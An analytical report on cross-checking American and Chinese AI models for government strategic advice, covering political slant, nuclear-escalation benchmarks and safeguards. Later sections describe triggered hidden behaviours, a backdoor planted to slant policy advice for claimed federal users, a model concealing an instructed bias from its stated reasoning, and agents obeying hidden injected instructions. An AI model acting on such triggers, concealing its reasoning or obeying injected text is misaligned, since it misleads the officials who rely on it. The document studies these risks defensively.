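American and Chinese models can lean mildly in opposite directions when prompted in English but both favour China when prompted in Mandarin. If switching to Mandarin shifts both groups by about the same amount, the American models average roughly +0.5 in English and −0.3 in Mandarin, while the Chinese models average −0.3 and −1.2. Pairing an American model prompted in Mandarin with a Chinese model prompted in English would offset almost nothing, because their average leans are about the same.

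In English, American and Chinese models often lean the same way, towards Western governments, when they judge foreign leaders or consider who supports a proposal. Chupilkin's scores suggest that when the prompt asks for reasons, DeepSeek can be expected to criticise a proposal because China supports it. Such criticism may therefore not deserve extra weight as a statement against interest, even though it comes from a Chinese model.

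## What the models recommend in crises

A model's lean on political questions doesn't necessarily carry over to its advice in a crisis. Researchers have asked both American and Chinese models to make crisis decisions, such as whether to threaten, strike, negotiate or wait. Nobody knows the right answers, so these studies can't measure which country's models advise better, but they can measure whether a model's origin predicts its advice. The gap between the two countries' models matters only if it is large compared with the differences among models from the same country and with the changes in a single model's answers when the question is repeated.

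### The first foreign policy benchmark

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI built the first large test of this kind. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries in each scenario to produce 66,473 questions, which they gave to seven models from 2024. Only one, Alibaba's Qwen2, was Chinese.

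Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 were about as escalatory, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were significantly more restrained.

The team later added DeepSeek-V3. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* said it shared a hawkish tendency with other Chinese models, but its answers on escalation were also similar to those of Gemini and the smallest Llama model. The published version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), puts these three models and Qwen2 in the same escalatory group. An analyst who used Qwen2 to check Gemini would therefore have paired two hawkish models. Checking Gemini against GPT-4o, another American model, would have produced more disagreement.

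All the models, including the Chinese ones, gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. If this was a mistake, comparing American and Chinese models would not have revealed it.

### Advice on nuclear weapons

The same team then built a larger test about nuclear weapons, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They first published results in August and revised them in November. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. The rest are divided equally among arms control, stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

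In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The table shows the revised results.

| Model | Country | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Rejects arms control | Strongest intervention against another state's programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
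| GLM-4.7 | China | 23% | 1.0% | 72% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 20% | 0.8% | 53% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 16% | 0.9% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 15% | under 0.1% | 44% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 13% | 1.9% | 69% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 10% | 0% | 54% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 10% | 0.7% | 48% | 8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 8% | 0.7% | 41% | 6% |

The most escalatory model, Z.ai's GLM, and the least escalatory, Baidu's ERNIE, are both Chinese. On average, the Chinese models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 17% of the time, and the American models did so 12% of the time. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the 15-point gap between GLM and ERNIE.

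The gap could also easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and 16 of them produce a gap at least as large. Gemini, an American model, has the highest rate for nuclear use alone.

On arms control, the two countries' averages differ by only one point, and ERNIE and GLM are again at opposite ends. The best evidence of a national difference is in the advice on stopping other states' nuclear programmes, where the Chinese models chose the strongest intervention 8% of the time on average and the American models 5%. Only eight of the 70 possible splits give a difference that large, although much of the gap comes from Claude's very low rate.

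### Comparing pairs of models

A cross-check uses two particular models, so the differences between pairs matter more than national averages. A simple measure of difference is the share of one model's answers that would have to change for its overall pattern to match the other's. In escalation, this share averages 14.0% for an American model paired with a Chinese one, slightly less than for two American models (15.4%) or two Chinese models (15.8%).

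Three of the four American models had a Chinese model as their closest match: DeepSeek for GPT-5.2, Qwen for Claude and ERNIE for Gemini. GPT-5.2 differed from DeepSeek by only 7%, but from Gemini by 23%. An analyst who wanted a second opinion unlike GPT-5.2's would have done better to choose Gemini than DeepSeek.

Two models can also have the same overall pattern but recommend force in different scenarios. An earlier version of the paper, which covered seven models, therefore compared answers within each scenario. It used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two models choose each option at the same rate as each other and grows as their choices diverge. The table shows the averages of those distances.

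| Subject | Two Chinese models | Two American models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Arms control | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Stopping other states' programmes | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The Chinese models were noticeably more alike on arms control, so a model's country of origin may matter somewhat there. Origin made almost no difference on escalation. ERNIE and GPT were the closest pair both on escalation and on stopping other states' programmes.

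In about half of the escalation scenarios, all seven models gave the same answer most often. If that answer was wrong, a second model from either country would usually have repeated the mistake.

### When the same model changes its answer

Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer to an escalation prompt all five times in only 43% of cases. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek the least, at 25%. On 42% of prompts, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and something milder at least once. On 23% of prompts, its five answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

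The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of these changes. The order probably had little effect in the escalation scenarios, because each model chose each position on the list between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

This instability makes a single comparison hard to interpret. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of its answers to a question, two of its answers will differ on whether to make the threat 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). An analyst who asks GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek once each could easily mistake this variation for a disagreement between an American and a Chinese view.

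### Why an earlier warning singled out Chinese models

Two of the researchers had already gone further in a CSIS article published before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, warning of escalatory tendencies in Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek. They reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen each chose nuclear threats about 20% of the time. They also reported that these two models were the most likely to recommend that states acquire nuclear weapons.

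The figures for threats and use match the earlier version of the paper, but the revised results are quite different.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use, earlier | Nuclear threat or use, revised | Acquiring nuclear weapons, earlier | Acquiring nuclear weapons, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen | 24% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama | 15% | 10% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
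| Gemini | 14% | 13% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GLM | 14% | 23% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| ERNIE | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT | 7% | 15% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek's rate for nuclear use alone fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. In the revised results, it recommended acquiring nuclear weapons in about three of 4,265 answers. None of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on that subject.

Even the earlier results didn't show a general tendency among Chinese models to escalate. ERNIE was almost as restrained as GPT, and Llama recommended acquiring nuclear weapons slightly more often than Qwen did. The article did note that some American models had been about as escalatory as Qwen2 in the older benchmark.

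The order of the options may explain part of the change. The earlier test always listed them in the same order, with nuclear use last, so a model that tended to choose later options would have looked more aggressive. Llama tends to do this on two-option questions. In the revised arms control test, it chose the second option 65% of the time, whatever that option was. It chose "cooperate" 64% of the time when that option always came second, and 52% after the researchers began shuffling the order.

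But DeepSeek shows little preference for the last option in the revised escalation test, so the order of the options probably explains only a small part of why it chose nuclear use less often. The team may also have tested different releases of some models or changed the instructions. The earlier test allowed only single-letter answers, which the researchers warned could affect how well the models reasoned about a scenario.

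The earlier significance tests may overstate the evidence, especially for the advice on acquiring nuclear weapons. They counted every answer separately, although many came from repeated runs or from the same scenario with different countries. There were 4,265 answers but only 25 scenarios, or about 170 answers per scenario. If a model recommended acquiring nuclear weapons every time in one scenario and never in the others, its overall rate would be 4%, and counting answers separately could make that look like strong evidence of a general tendency.

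### The effect of the situation

The state a model advises can matter more than the model's origin. Overall, the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. GLM's rates were 55% and 13%.

All the models except Gemini recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising China than when advising the United States. The difference was about 7 points for GLM and 6 for DeepSeek, but also 5 for Llama, so there was no simple pattern of models favouring their own country. In the older benchmark, by contrast, Western states got the more hawkish advice, although its scenarios mostly concerned conventional force.

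The wording of the question also affects the advice. In one version, the researchers added two sentences saying that analysts saw the other side's actions as a critical threat to national survival, and that some decision makers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's rate of recommending nuclear threats or use rose from 16% to 24%, and GLM's and GPT-5.2's rose by about 4 points each. The other five models showed no reliable change. DeepSeek's 8-point increase is larger than the 5-point gap between the average rates for American and Chinese models.

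In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers trained a program to predict when a model's most common answer would be a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They scored it by how often it gave a higher risk to a nuclear case than to a non-nuclear one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program scored 0.90 when given only the scenario and wording, 0.66 when given only the model, and 0.60 when given only information about the countries in the scenario. Model origin (American or Chinese) scores only about 0.56 when the same measure is applied to the models' overall rates.

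All of these results come from fixed lists of options, which can hide what a model would otherwise recommend. The researchers repeated 17 prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. They chose it most often on arms control, where 14 of 24 answers rejected both cooperating and refusing, and instead attached conditions to an agreement. An analyst who asks for a free-form recommendation may therefore find that two models differ over conditions the benchmark doesn't measure.

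Most of the eight models also have newer successors. DeepSeek's results changed between the two versions of the paper, so an old ranking may no longer apply.

### Crises that develop over several rounds

Real crises develop over time, and advice that looks similar at first may diverge later. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models four exercises that instructors had designed for graduate students. The exercises covered the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, the models chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

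Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral matched the students' choices on 46% to 54% of first-round decisions. Qwen matched them on 32%, and Grok, from the American company xAI, on 25%. The first four models also made fairly similar choices to one another, while Qwen and Grok differed more from them.

Grok was at least as far from the students' choices as Qwen was, so the results don't show a clear split between Chinese and Western models. The study also tested only one Chinese model, so it can't show whether Qwen's differences are specific to Qwen or come from its being Chinese.

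The pattern weakened in the second round, when Qwen matched the students on 27% of decisions, about the same as Claude's 26%. Gemini and ChatGPT each matched 33%. That round had only 45 decisions, so chance could move a figure by 6 or 7 points. The researchers also don't report running the models more than once, so they can't tell how often each model would have changed its choices. A model that matched the students didn't necessarily give good advice, because the students may have been wrong.

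The models gave similar reasons even when they chose different actions. Strategic stability and de-escalation was the main argument in about a third of each model's explanations, and the researchers found little adversarial reasoning. Qwen's and ChatGPT's explanations were the most cooperative. An analyst trying to anticipate an aggressive opponent could therefore find the same weakness in an American and a Chinese model.

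Large differences also appear in simulations without any Chinese models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. When a crisis had no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and never won. When it faced defeat by a deadline, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. For an analyst using GPT-5.2, adding a deadline to the question could change the advice more than switching to another model would.

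### Nuclear advice in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of the prompt changes a model's advice. Each model advised Alpha, a fictional state with nuclear weapons, in a contest over resources with Beta, which had none. The models saw a fixed history of nine rounds, which left Alpha losing, level or winning, and chose only Alpha's last move.

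The instructions made a nuclear launch the safest way to win. Alpha's leaders expected victory, Beta couldn't retaliate, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often each model launched in 30 attempts.

| Model | Country | Losing, English | Level, English | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
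| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | US | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | US | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

The two Chinese models launched in almost every case, but so did GPT-5.2 and Mistral. Among the American models, Claude Opus never launched when the two sides were level, while GPT-5.2 always did. An analyst using GPT-5.2 would have gotten different advice from Claude Opus, but not from Qwen.

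Prompting in Japanese made a large difference for the Claude models and Gemini Pro. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha winning, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Without the instruction, it launched only 40% of the time in English, so the instruction itself had a strong effect. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral cost of a strike, although the prompt didn't.

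Claude Opus translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording may have affected the results. But Gemini Pro, which had no part in the translation, also became more restrained in Japanese. Touchent tested French and Portuguese too, but not Chinese, so the experiment can't show whether American and Chinese models would respond differently from each other when prompted in Chinese.

These launch rates are a poor guide to what the models would recommend in a real crisis. In the nuclear benchmark, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both recommended nuclear use less than 1% of the time. In Touchent's game, in English, GPT-5.2 always launched and DeepSeek launched at least 83% of the time. The rules and goals in the prompt therefore affected the results far more than the choice between these two models did.

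### Predictions that can be scored

Advice in a crisis usually rests on predictions, such as whether an opponent will back down, and researchers can score these once the outcome is known. The forecasting studies described earlier don't suggest that a model's country of origin is a good guide to its accuracy. But those studies used general questions, and a model that predicts elections well may still misjudge a military threat.

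Predicting public opinion is another task with known answers. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested how well American and Chinese models could predict individual answers to surveys in both countries. On an American question about abortion, DeepSeek-V3 was right 53% of the time, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were each right at most 46% of the time. On a Chinese question about capitalism, Qwen2.5 was right 54% of the time and DeepSeek 36%.

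A Chinese model was the most accurate on the American question, and two Chinese models were 18 points apart on the Chinese one. These are only two of the survey questions, so they don't establish which country's models are better overall, but they show that a ministry can't assume a Chinese model will be accurate about Chinese opinion.

A ministry could compare two models on its own past questions, but it would need many of them. Suppose the models' average squared errors are 0.18 and 0.20, and the difference between their squared errors on each question has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The ministry would need about 225 unrelated questions before the gap of 0.02 was twice its standard error. Few ministries will have that many crisis forecasts with known outcomes, and by the time they do, both models may be out of date.

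## Running the check: procedure, secrecy and tampering

If a ministry can't score two models on past crises, it has to judge the second opinion largely by how the ministry obtained it. A careful procedure can rule out the most common false signals, such as agreement between nearly identical models or disagreement due to chance. It can also limit what the check reveals to a rival, but it can't remove every danger.

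### Preparing the models

The analyst should first find out which base model each product is built on, because two products built on the same one don't provide independent checks. A product's name is poor evidence of its base model. As the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees point out, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Colville and colleagues say the loose licences of Chinese open models allow this.

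The analyst should then run open-weight models on machines the ministry controls. This keeps the question private, avoids the developer's filters and prevents the model from changing during the check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US standards institute NIST, works in a similar way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They warned that Z.ai's own service, or another company's, might give different results.

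CAISI's staff used a compressed version of the model, apparently the one that Z.ai runs for customers. They repeated two of the developer's published tests to confirm that their copy worked. A ministry should do the same, since a faulty installation can produce bad answers that look like foreign bias. Settings also affect performance. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

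### Putting the question

A good question names the action, the countries and a date, so that the answers can later be checked against events. The analyst should put it to each model in a fresh conversation, without mentioning the other model's answer or the answer the ministry hopes for. Both models should get the same background documents, because one model's training data may include more recent events. But an error in those documents will affect both answers, so it is worth also asking each model once without them.

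Each model needs to answer the same prompt several times. In the nuclear tests by Jensen and colleagues, 78% of DeepSeek's recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons came from prompts where it had also given a non-nuclear answer. An analyst who asked only once could easily have got a nuclear recommendation that the model didn't give every time.

Even five identical answers are weak evidence that a model answers a question consistently. A model that gives a particular answer only 55% of the time will give it five times in a row about once in 20 attempts. To have the same chance of giving 20 identical answers in a row, it would have to give that answer 86% of the time. If the question has a list of options, the analyst should shuffle them each time.

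The analyst should also ask in both English and Chinese. In late 2025, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. English isn't always safer, though, because Colville and colleagues found that some Qwen models also gave certain answers shaped by official guidance only in English. A person should check the translation, because the effect of a small change in wording can be mistaken for an effect of language.

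The analyst should also swap the countries in the question, as researchers do when they test models for national slant. A model can examine one side's case more harshly or add caveats to it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which concerns left and right in American politics, notes that each such choice may be defensible on its own.

Swaps work best for judgements, such as whether a blockade would be justified. For predictions, a different answer may be correct because the countries differ. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is a good reason to give China different advice.

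### Questions with known answers

The analyst should mix the real question with others on the same subject that the ministry can already answer. General test scores are a poor substitute, since a model may be reliable on trade but not on Taiwan. The best questions concern events after both models' training data ended, because the outcome of an older event may be in that data.

Official evaluations cover only part of this. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. But its assessment of GLM-5.2 the following July covered abilities, security and safeguards, not political slant. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking skills.

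The results may also come too late. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models had been slow and sporadic. CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

### Comparing facts before verdicts

Two models can make the same recommendation for incompatible reasons, or different recommendations because they disagree on a single assumption. The analyst should therefore list the facts and assumptions in each answer before looking at the recommendations. If one model expects an ally to open its ports and the other doesn't, the ministry can investigate whether the ally would.

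A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model a political identity and told it to hide that identity. The identity still affected the model's choices but never appeared in its written reasoning. An ordinary model has no such instruction, but the analyst can't assume its stated reasons are complete.

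Changing an assumption and asking again is safer. If the user tells both models that the ally will open its ports and their advice converges, the assumption probably explained the disagreement. If the advice doesn't change, something else caused the disagreement.

The analyst should then trace each important fact to a source outside the models, such as a government notice or trade figures. This catches invented facts and shows when both models rely on the same report, which the ministry should count as one piece of evidence.

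### The same-country control

Suppose an American model gives an event a 70% chance and a Chinese model gives it 58%. The gap could come from Chinese training, but any two models might differ by 12 points, and so might two runs of the same model. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst needs to run the first model again and put the same question to a second American model.

If these answers differ from the first as much as the Chinese model's answer does, the Chinese model's origin has had no visible effect. One question is too few to establish this, so the ministry should compare the models on many. The table gives two invented results, each showing the average difference from the first American model's forecasts over 40 questions.

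| Compared with the first American model | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run of the same model | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second American model | 12 points | 12 points |
| Chinese model | 13 points | 22 points |

In the first result, the ministry could have used a second American model and avoided the risks of a Chinese one. In the second, the Chinese model differs by an extra 10 points, which could be due to its origin, refusals or lower ability.

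The second American model should be about as capable as the Chinese one, to reduce the effect of ability on the comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In April, it had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). A fair control is therefore often an American model six to eight months older than the Chinese one.

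Two or three models from each country give a more reliable comparison than one. GPT-5.2 gave nuclear advice much closer to DeepSeek's than to Gemini's, so using only Gemini as the control would have made DeepSeek look unusually similar to GPT-5.2. The ministry should also compare the results by subject, because a difference on Taiwan can disappear in an average that includes trade and energy.

The ministry wants to know which second model contradicts more of the first model's mistakes. A model that disagrees more often isn't necessarily more useful, since one that guessed at random would also disagree often. Suppose the Chinese model contradicts 60% of the mistakes and the second American model 40%. The ministry would need roughly 50 of the first model's mistakes to see that difference clearly. If the first model is right 80% of the time, collecting that many would take about 250 questions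 with known answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a European trade ministry learns in January 2027 that Washington may tighten its controls on chip exports to China. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026), by the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes the 2022 controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. In 2024, Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and software.

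The ministry worries about its factories' supply of Chinese minerals. It asks two American models, A and B, and a Chinese model, C, "If Washington bans sales of spare parts for older chip-making machines to China by 1 March, will Beijing announce new limits on mineral exports within 90 days?" All three models have open weights and run on machines with no internet connection. The models' answers below are invented.

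| Model and prompt language | Average probability over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| A, English | 70% |
| A, English, repeated | 68% |
| A, Chinese | 66% |
| B, English | 55% |
| C, English | 58% |
| C, Chinese | 63% |

In English, C differs from A by 12 points and B differs from A by 15, so C's Chinese origin has added nothing visible to the forecast.

The ministry then compares the assumptions. A's answers assume that talks between Washington and Beijing would break down, while B's and C's assume that they would continue. When the ministry tells A that the talks will continue, A's forecast falls to 57%. Most of the original gap came from this one assumption, which the ministry's diplomats can look into. Comparing A with either B or C alone would have revealed it.

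**Agreement.** With that assumption settled, all three forecasts lie between 55% and 58%. Together they deserve little more confidence than one forecast, because all three are based on the same event. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The ministry can find both governments' notices, which confirm that this happened. Model A also cites a later Chinese notice that the ministry can't find, so the ministry disregards that argument.

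Next, the ministry asks in Chinese which Chinese agencies would oppose new mineral limits. A's answer lists the industry ministry and the governments of mining provinces. C refuses the question in 17 of 20 runs, returning only a statement that China opposes the abuse of export controls and will take all necessary measures to protect its interests.

Chinese ministries often use this language. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, quotes the commerce ministry making a similar promise in October. C's answer names no agencies and makes no prediction, so it neither supports nor contradicts A. It also isn't a sign that Chinese officials are divided, since C would probably give the same answer if they were united. The ministry running the check marks A's claim as unchecked and takes it to a human specialist.

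The ministry also asks whether mineral limits would cost American buyers more than Chinese producers. Beijing would like foreigners to believe they would, because that makes the threat of limits more frightening. But C answers no in 16 of 20 runs, against Beijing's interest, on the grounds that buyers would find other suppliers and Chinese mines would lose sales permanently.

C's denial deserves extra weight only if C usually leans towards Beijing on such questions. The ministry had tested for this lean with 20 checkable claims about earlier trade disputes, all flattering to Beijing. C denied one of the ten true claims and four of the ten false ones, so a denial was four times as likely for a false claim. That ratio would lower the ministry's confidence in the new claim from 50% to 20%. But with only ten claims of each kind, the true ratio could be close to 1. If the ministry cautiously uses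 a ratio of 2, its confidence falls only to 33%.

The ministry then swaps the countries and asks whether American limits on a material that China needs would cost Chinese buyers more than American producers. C answers no in 15 of 20 runs. A yes would have meant that C took the American side both times, so its first answer didn't go against its lean. C may be applying a general rule that export limits hurt the exporter, which would make its first answer weaker evidence about minerals. The ministry can learn more by checking C's reasoning against trade figures from after the 2024 ban.

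If Washington imposes the new ban, the ministry will know by the end of May whether Beijing responded. It can then add the question to its set of questions with known answers.

### What a hosted service can learn

A question sent to a company's servers can reveal what a government is considering. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The model refused to help the user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it edited status reports on similar operations. From these prompts, OpenAI learned that the operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. It banned the account and published its findings.

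A few months later, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed another network, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. Both groups had broken OpenAI's rules, which gave the company a reason to investigate them. A trade ministry asking about minerals probably wouldn't attract the same attention, but its questions would still be on a foreign company's servers, where the company or its government might read them.

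American officials have the same concern about Chinese services. They banned DeepSeek from federal agencies partly because its servers are in China and Beijing might obtain sensitive data, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

A thorough cross-check reveals more about the ministry's plans than a single question does. Running a question 20 times in each of two languages, with and without the countries swapped, produces 80 nearly identical prompts. Anyone who read them could work out which policy the ministry was considering, when it expected a decision and which consequence it feared. Follow-up questions would show which answers had worried it.

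A ministry could disguise its question by removing names and dates, but the answer would be less useful. If the question is about invented countries, the answer will leave out most of the model's information about the real ones. The ministry could also run a Chinese model on servers rented from a domestic company. This keeps the question out of China, but the ministry still has to trust the company.

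### Behaviour that appears only on certain topics

Running a model privately doesn't change what is in its weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that an irrelevant political detail could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. The American security company gave the downloaded model 50 programming tasks and varied who the program was for. Normally, 19% of the programs had security flaws, but the rate rose to 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

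CrowdStrike tested 121 such descriptions, so a few large differences could have arisen by chance. But several descriptions that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had clearly worse results. The model also refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure programs. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with bad things, and that this affected unrelated work. If so, a model could make a worse economic estimate because the question mentions Taiwan, without refusing or reciting anything. No one appears to have tested this. A ministry could test it by asking the model to do the same checkable calculation with and without the sensitive name.

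Someone could also plant such behaviour deliberately. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a small model to slant its advice only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). An analyst who tested that model without mentioning a government job would have found nothing wrong.

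They built it to test a way of finding hidden behaviour. The tester takes a trusted model and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Because the hidden behaviour never appears in this training, the trusted model doesn't learn to imitate it. If the two models' internal activity differs sharply on a new prompt, the tester knows where to look for hidden behaviour.

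The method detected the slanted policy advice, but by most measures less clearly than the other behaviours the researchers had planted. It also detected political censorship in small Qwen and DeepSeek models, though the signal was generally weaker. Using it on the largest Chinese models would be far more expensive, and it works only if the test prompts come close to the hidden subject.

An easier precaution is to ask the same question while posing as different users. If a model's advice changes when the user appears to be a ministry rather than a student, the ministry should find out why before relying on it. The change may be justified, since a student and a minister need different advice, but the facts and forecasts should stay about the same.

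There appears to be no public evidence that a Chinese or American company has planted false strategic advice for foreign officials. This is only mildly reassuring, because the House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss ways that Chinese models behave differently.

### Why a state might shape its model

If a state knows that foreign governments consult models built in its country, it has a reason to influence the answers. Colville and colleagues report that Chinese officials and scholars see AI as a way to spread positive stories about China and break through what they call the Western "information cocoon". This is evidence of a motive to influence foreign audiences in general, but not of a plan to mislead ministries. American officials could have a similar motive, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of the leading American models.

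The ministry can make such influence harder by using models from several developers and keeping copies of older versions. A model downloaded before a crisis can't contain changes made in response to it. It also won't have information about the crisis, so the ministry has to supply the recent facts. If a newer version gives a very different answer on one subject, the cause could be deliberate influence or ordinary retraining.

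Switching to a product built on a Chinese model may or may not avoid the lean. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a second model, which researchers had distilled from it, answered that China had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. By contrast, CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed stronger political effects than R1 itself.

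### What running a model locally removes

Outsiders can also influence an answer through the documents a model reads. A web page or email may contain hidden instructions, and a model working as an agent may follow them instead of the user's. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. GLM-5.2 did much better the following year. No publicly available attack succeeded against it, though it was less resistant to tailored attacks than closed American models were.

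Running a model locally doesn't prevent this, but it lets the ministry limit the damage. A model that can only read a few checked documents and write text can't send files to anyone.

| Danger | Does running the model on offline machines remove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer or its government reads the questions | Yes |
| The company's filters block or cut off answers | Yes |
| The company gives a particular customer worse answers | Yes, unless the weights contain behaviour triggered by the prompt |
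| An update changes the model during the check | Yes |
| The company or its government cuts off access | Yes, for copies already downloaded |
| Slant and refusals from training | No |
| Behaviour that appears only on certain topics | No |
| Hidden instructions in documents | No, but the model can do less damage |
| Errors shared with the first model | No |

An offline model is only as private as the ministry's computers are secure. The stored prompts and answers may be more sensitive than the documents they draw on, because they record which options the ministry took seriously.

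### Bans and access limits

The Department of Homeland Security has banned American civilian agencies from using DeepSeek. The order dates from late July 2026 but became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes it as a ban on DeepSeek technology in all these agencies' IT systems. That seems to include a downloaded copy on an agency's own machines, even though such a copy sends nothing to servers in China. The Chinese government criticised the ban, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

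Military buyers face limits on dealing with other Chinese companies. In July, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for most purposes. This restricts contracts, but many of Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download, so a military analyst would need legal advice before using one. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company, not downloads of its models.

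Cai predicted in August that Washington could exclude Chinese models without a general ban, through procurement rules, the Entity List, legal liability and security warnings. The DeepSeek order and the Alibaba memo fit that prediction for government users. American companies can still use Chinese models, as Airbnb and DoorDash do. Other governments have issued warnings too, including Taiwan's National Security Bureau in November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

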